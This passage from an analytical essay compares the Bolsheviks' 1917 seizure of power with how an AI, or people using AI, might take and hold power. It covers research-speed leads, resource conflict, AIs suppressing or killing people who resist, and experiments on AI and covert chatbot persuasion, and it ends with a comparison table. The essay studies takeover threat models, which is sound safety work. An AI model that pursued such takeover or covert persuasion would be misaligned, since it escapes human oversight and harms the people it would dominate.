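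Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that once AI surpasses people at AI research, the leading project could improve its systems much faster than its competitors, so a small lead could become a large one. The Bolsheviks never had a comparable technical advantage over the Whites. A side with such a lead could perhaps beat even united opponents.

Foreign governments, which were too busy with the world war to do much about Lenin in 1917, might act sooner against an AI or its users. A coup in the country with the most advanced AI might allow the coup's leaders to dominate the rest of the world, according to Forethought's report. If other governments believed this, they would have a strong reason to intervene early. But one of them might prefer to leave a rival in disorder, as Germany did when it left Lenin's government alone in 1918.

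Finally, the AIs taking power might be united or divided. Identical copies of one AI would have less to disagree about than the Bolshevik Central Committee, five of whose members resigned within two weeks of the seizure. Systems from different developers might have nothing in common except being AI.

### A taker that need not govern

Holding Russia was hard mostly because the Bolsheviks demanded grain, recruits and labour from the population. A government that wanted nothing from the villages could have left them alone.

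Once an AI could do without human labour, it might have no reason to assess harvests, register recruits or hold elections. It might only need people to keep away from its power stations, mines and data centres, and guarding those sites would take a far smaller force than governing Russia did. On this view, holding power would be much easier for an AI than it was for the Bolsheviks in the civil war.

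The number of sites could be large, however. Lee argued that a modern economy depends on work in many places, including a particular mine in Chile where someone has to be present. An AI holding one country would have to trade for what that country lacked, and foreign suppliers could cut it off. If it tried to produce everything itself, it would have to protect sites across the whole territory. Distance could then spread its forces thin, as it did Denikin's.

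The AI's need for resources could also bring it into conflict with people it had no wish to govern. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and nobody maintains the services people rely on. Russian peasants fought when the state took grain they needed to live on, and people losing their farmland or electricity would have as strong a reason to resist. To hold power, the AI would then have to suppress or kill them rather than administer them. Cotra points out that an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. An AI that still needed human technicians could not be indifferent to them.

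A few people who used AI to seize a state would probably still have to govern it, because people who seize a state usually want to rule it, collect its revenue and change how its people live. Machines might make this much easier by doing the work of the Cheka and the Food Commissariat, but the population could still disobey the ruler's orders. The argument that whoever takes over need not govern therefore applies mainly to an AI acting for itself once it can replace human labour. Until then it would have to persuade, pay or force people to work, so the argument leaves open whether it could get that far.

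### Whether an AI could win mass support

The Bolsheviks won over much of Petrograd by persuasion, and James Miller and other writers expect AI to be more persuasive than the Bolsheviks were. The best evidence is an experiment with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the main part, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

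The AI systems moved people's views by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for champion debaters. The debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. After further coaching, which included practice against the AI, they reached 9.7 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group.

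The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In a separate experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. The first version of the paper, which Clark reported in June, showed a smaller lead for the AI.

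Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. In the donation experiment, no effect remained on a new decision after about four and a half months. The effect of one conversation with an AI would therefore have mostly faded over the eight months between the fall of the tsar and the October rising.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested repeated exposure in conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the same unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert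 persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. This is reasonable for everyday use, but the covert chatbot argued only when users raised the topic, so the effect may have been small more because users rarely heard its case than because the case was weak. The experiment also covered only one policy, and people may be easier to persuade on questions they care less about, or harder to persuade on questions that affect their lives.

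Openness about a chatbot's aims can make it less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers told some participants before the conversation that the chatbot intended to persuade them, and showed them its instructions. This reduced its effect by at least 2 points on each of the 60 British policy issues tested. The Bolsheviks declared their aims openly for months and still gained support.

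There is little evidence of AI persuasion from outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use such systems, yet there is no sign of the large effects the studies would predict. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks it may be harder to turn this ability into real influence. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is because a persuader must first reach people and hold their attention, and few people would spend 14 minutes on a political argument without being paid.

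These studies do not support the claim that an AI could talk a population into backing it. The experiments found no lasting change close in size to the moderate socialists' loss of Petrograd and Moscow in 1917. Bolshevik agitators had help from a failed offensive, food shortages and Kornilov's revolt, and they offered listeners things they already wanted. They came back to the same factories and barracks week after week. An AI could talk to the same people even more often, and hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week. Neither team tested months of open argument with people who had come to listen, which would be the closest match to 1917.

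An AI might not need mass support, however. The October rising only needed most soldiers to stay in their barracks. Persuading soldiers to do nothing is easier than persuading them to fight, and an AI that worked through human proxies could concentrate on a small number of people. But argument alone did not make the soldiers indifferent in October. Their indifference came chiefly from the war. An AI with a productive workforce might have more to offer people than Lenin did, in which case its gifts would probably win it more support than its arguments.

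### The conditions compared

The table compares conditions in 1917 to 1921 with an AI's likely position before and after machines can replace most human labour. The last column is the most speculative because it depends on robots far more capable and durable than those of 2026.

| Condition | Russia, 1917 to 1921 | Before machines can replace human labour | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for other people's work | Very high: soldiers, officers, grain and clerks | Lower for clerks and planners, still high for soldiers, technicians and farmers | Low, if robots can also make and repair robots |
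| Loyalty of the taker's forces | Poor: millions deserted, and officers served under guard | Uncertain: human helpers could refuse or inform | No ordinary desertion, but one flaw or hidden loyalty could affect every copy |
| Target's forces stand aside | Yes, in Petrograd: the garrison had been in mutiny since February | Unlikely in a stable state, unless the taker already commands them | Depends on who controls the state's automated forces |
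| Divided opponents | Yes, both in 1917 and in the civil war | Likely, but rivals would have similar AI | Matters less if one developer has a large lead |
| Need to govern the population | Yes: the state wanted grain, recruits and labour | Yes, for the same reasons | Perhaps not for an AI acting for itself; probably yes for people using AI |
| Mass support | Strong in the two capitals and the nearby armies, weaker elsewhere | Doubtful: measured effects fade or stay small | Still doubtful, but less necessary |
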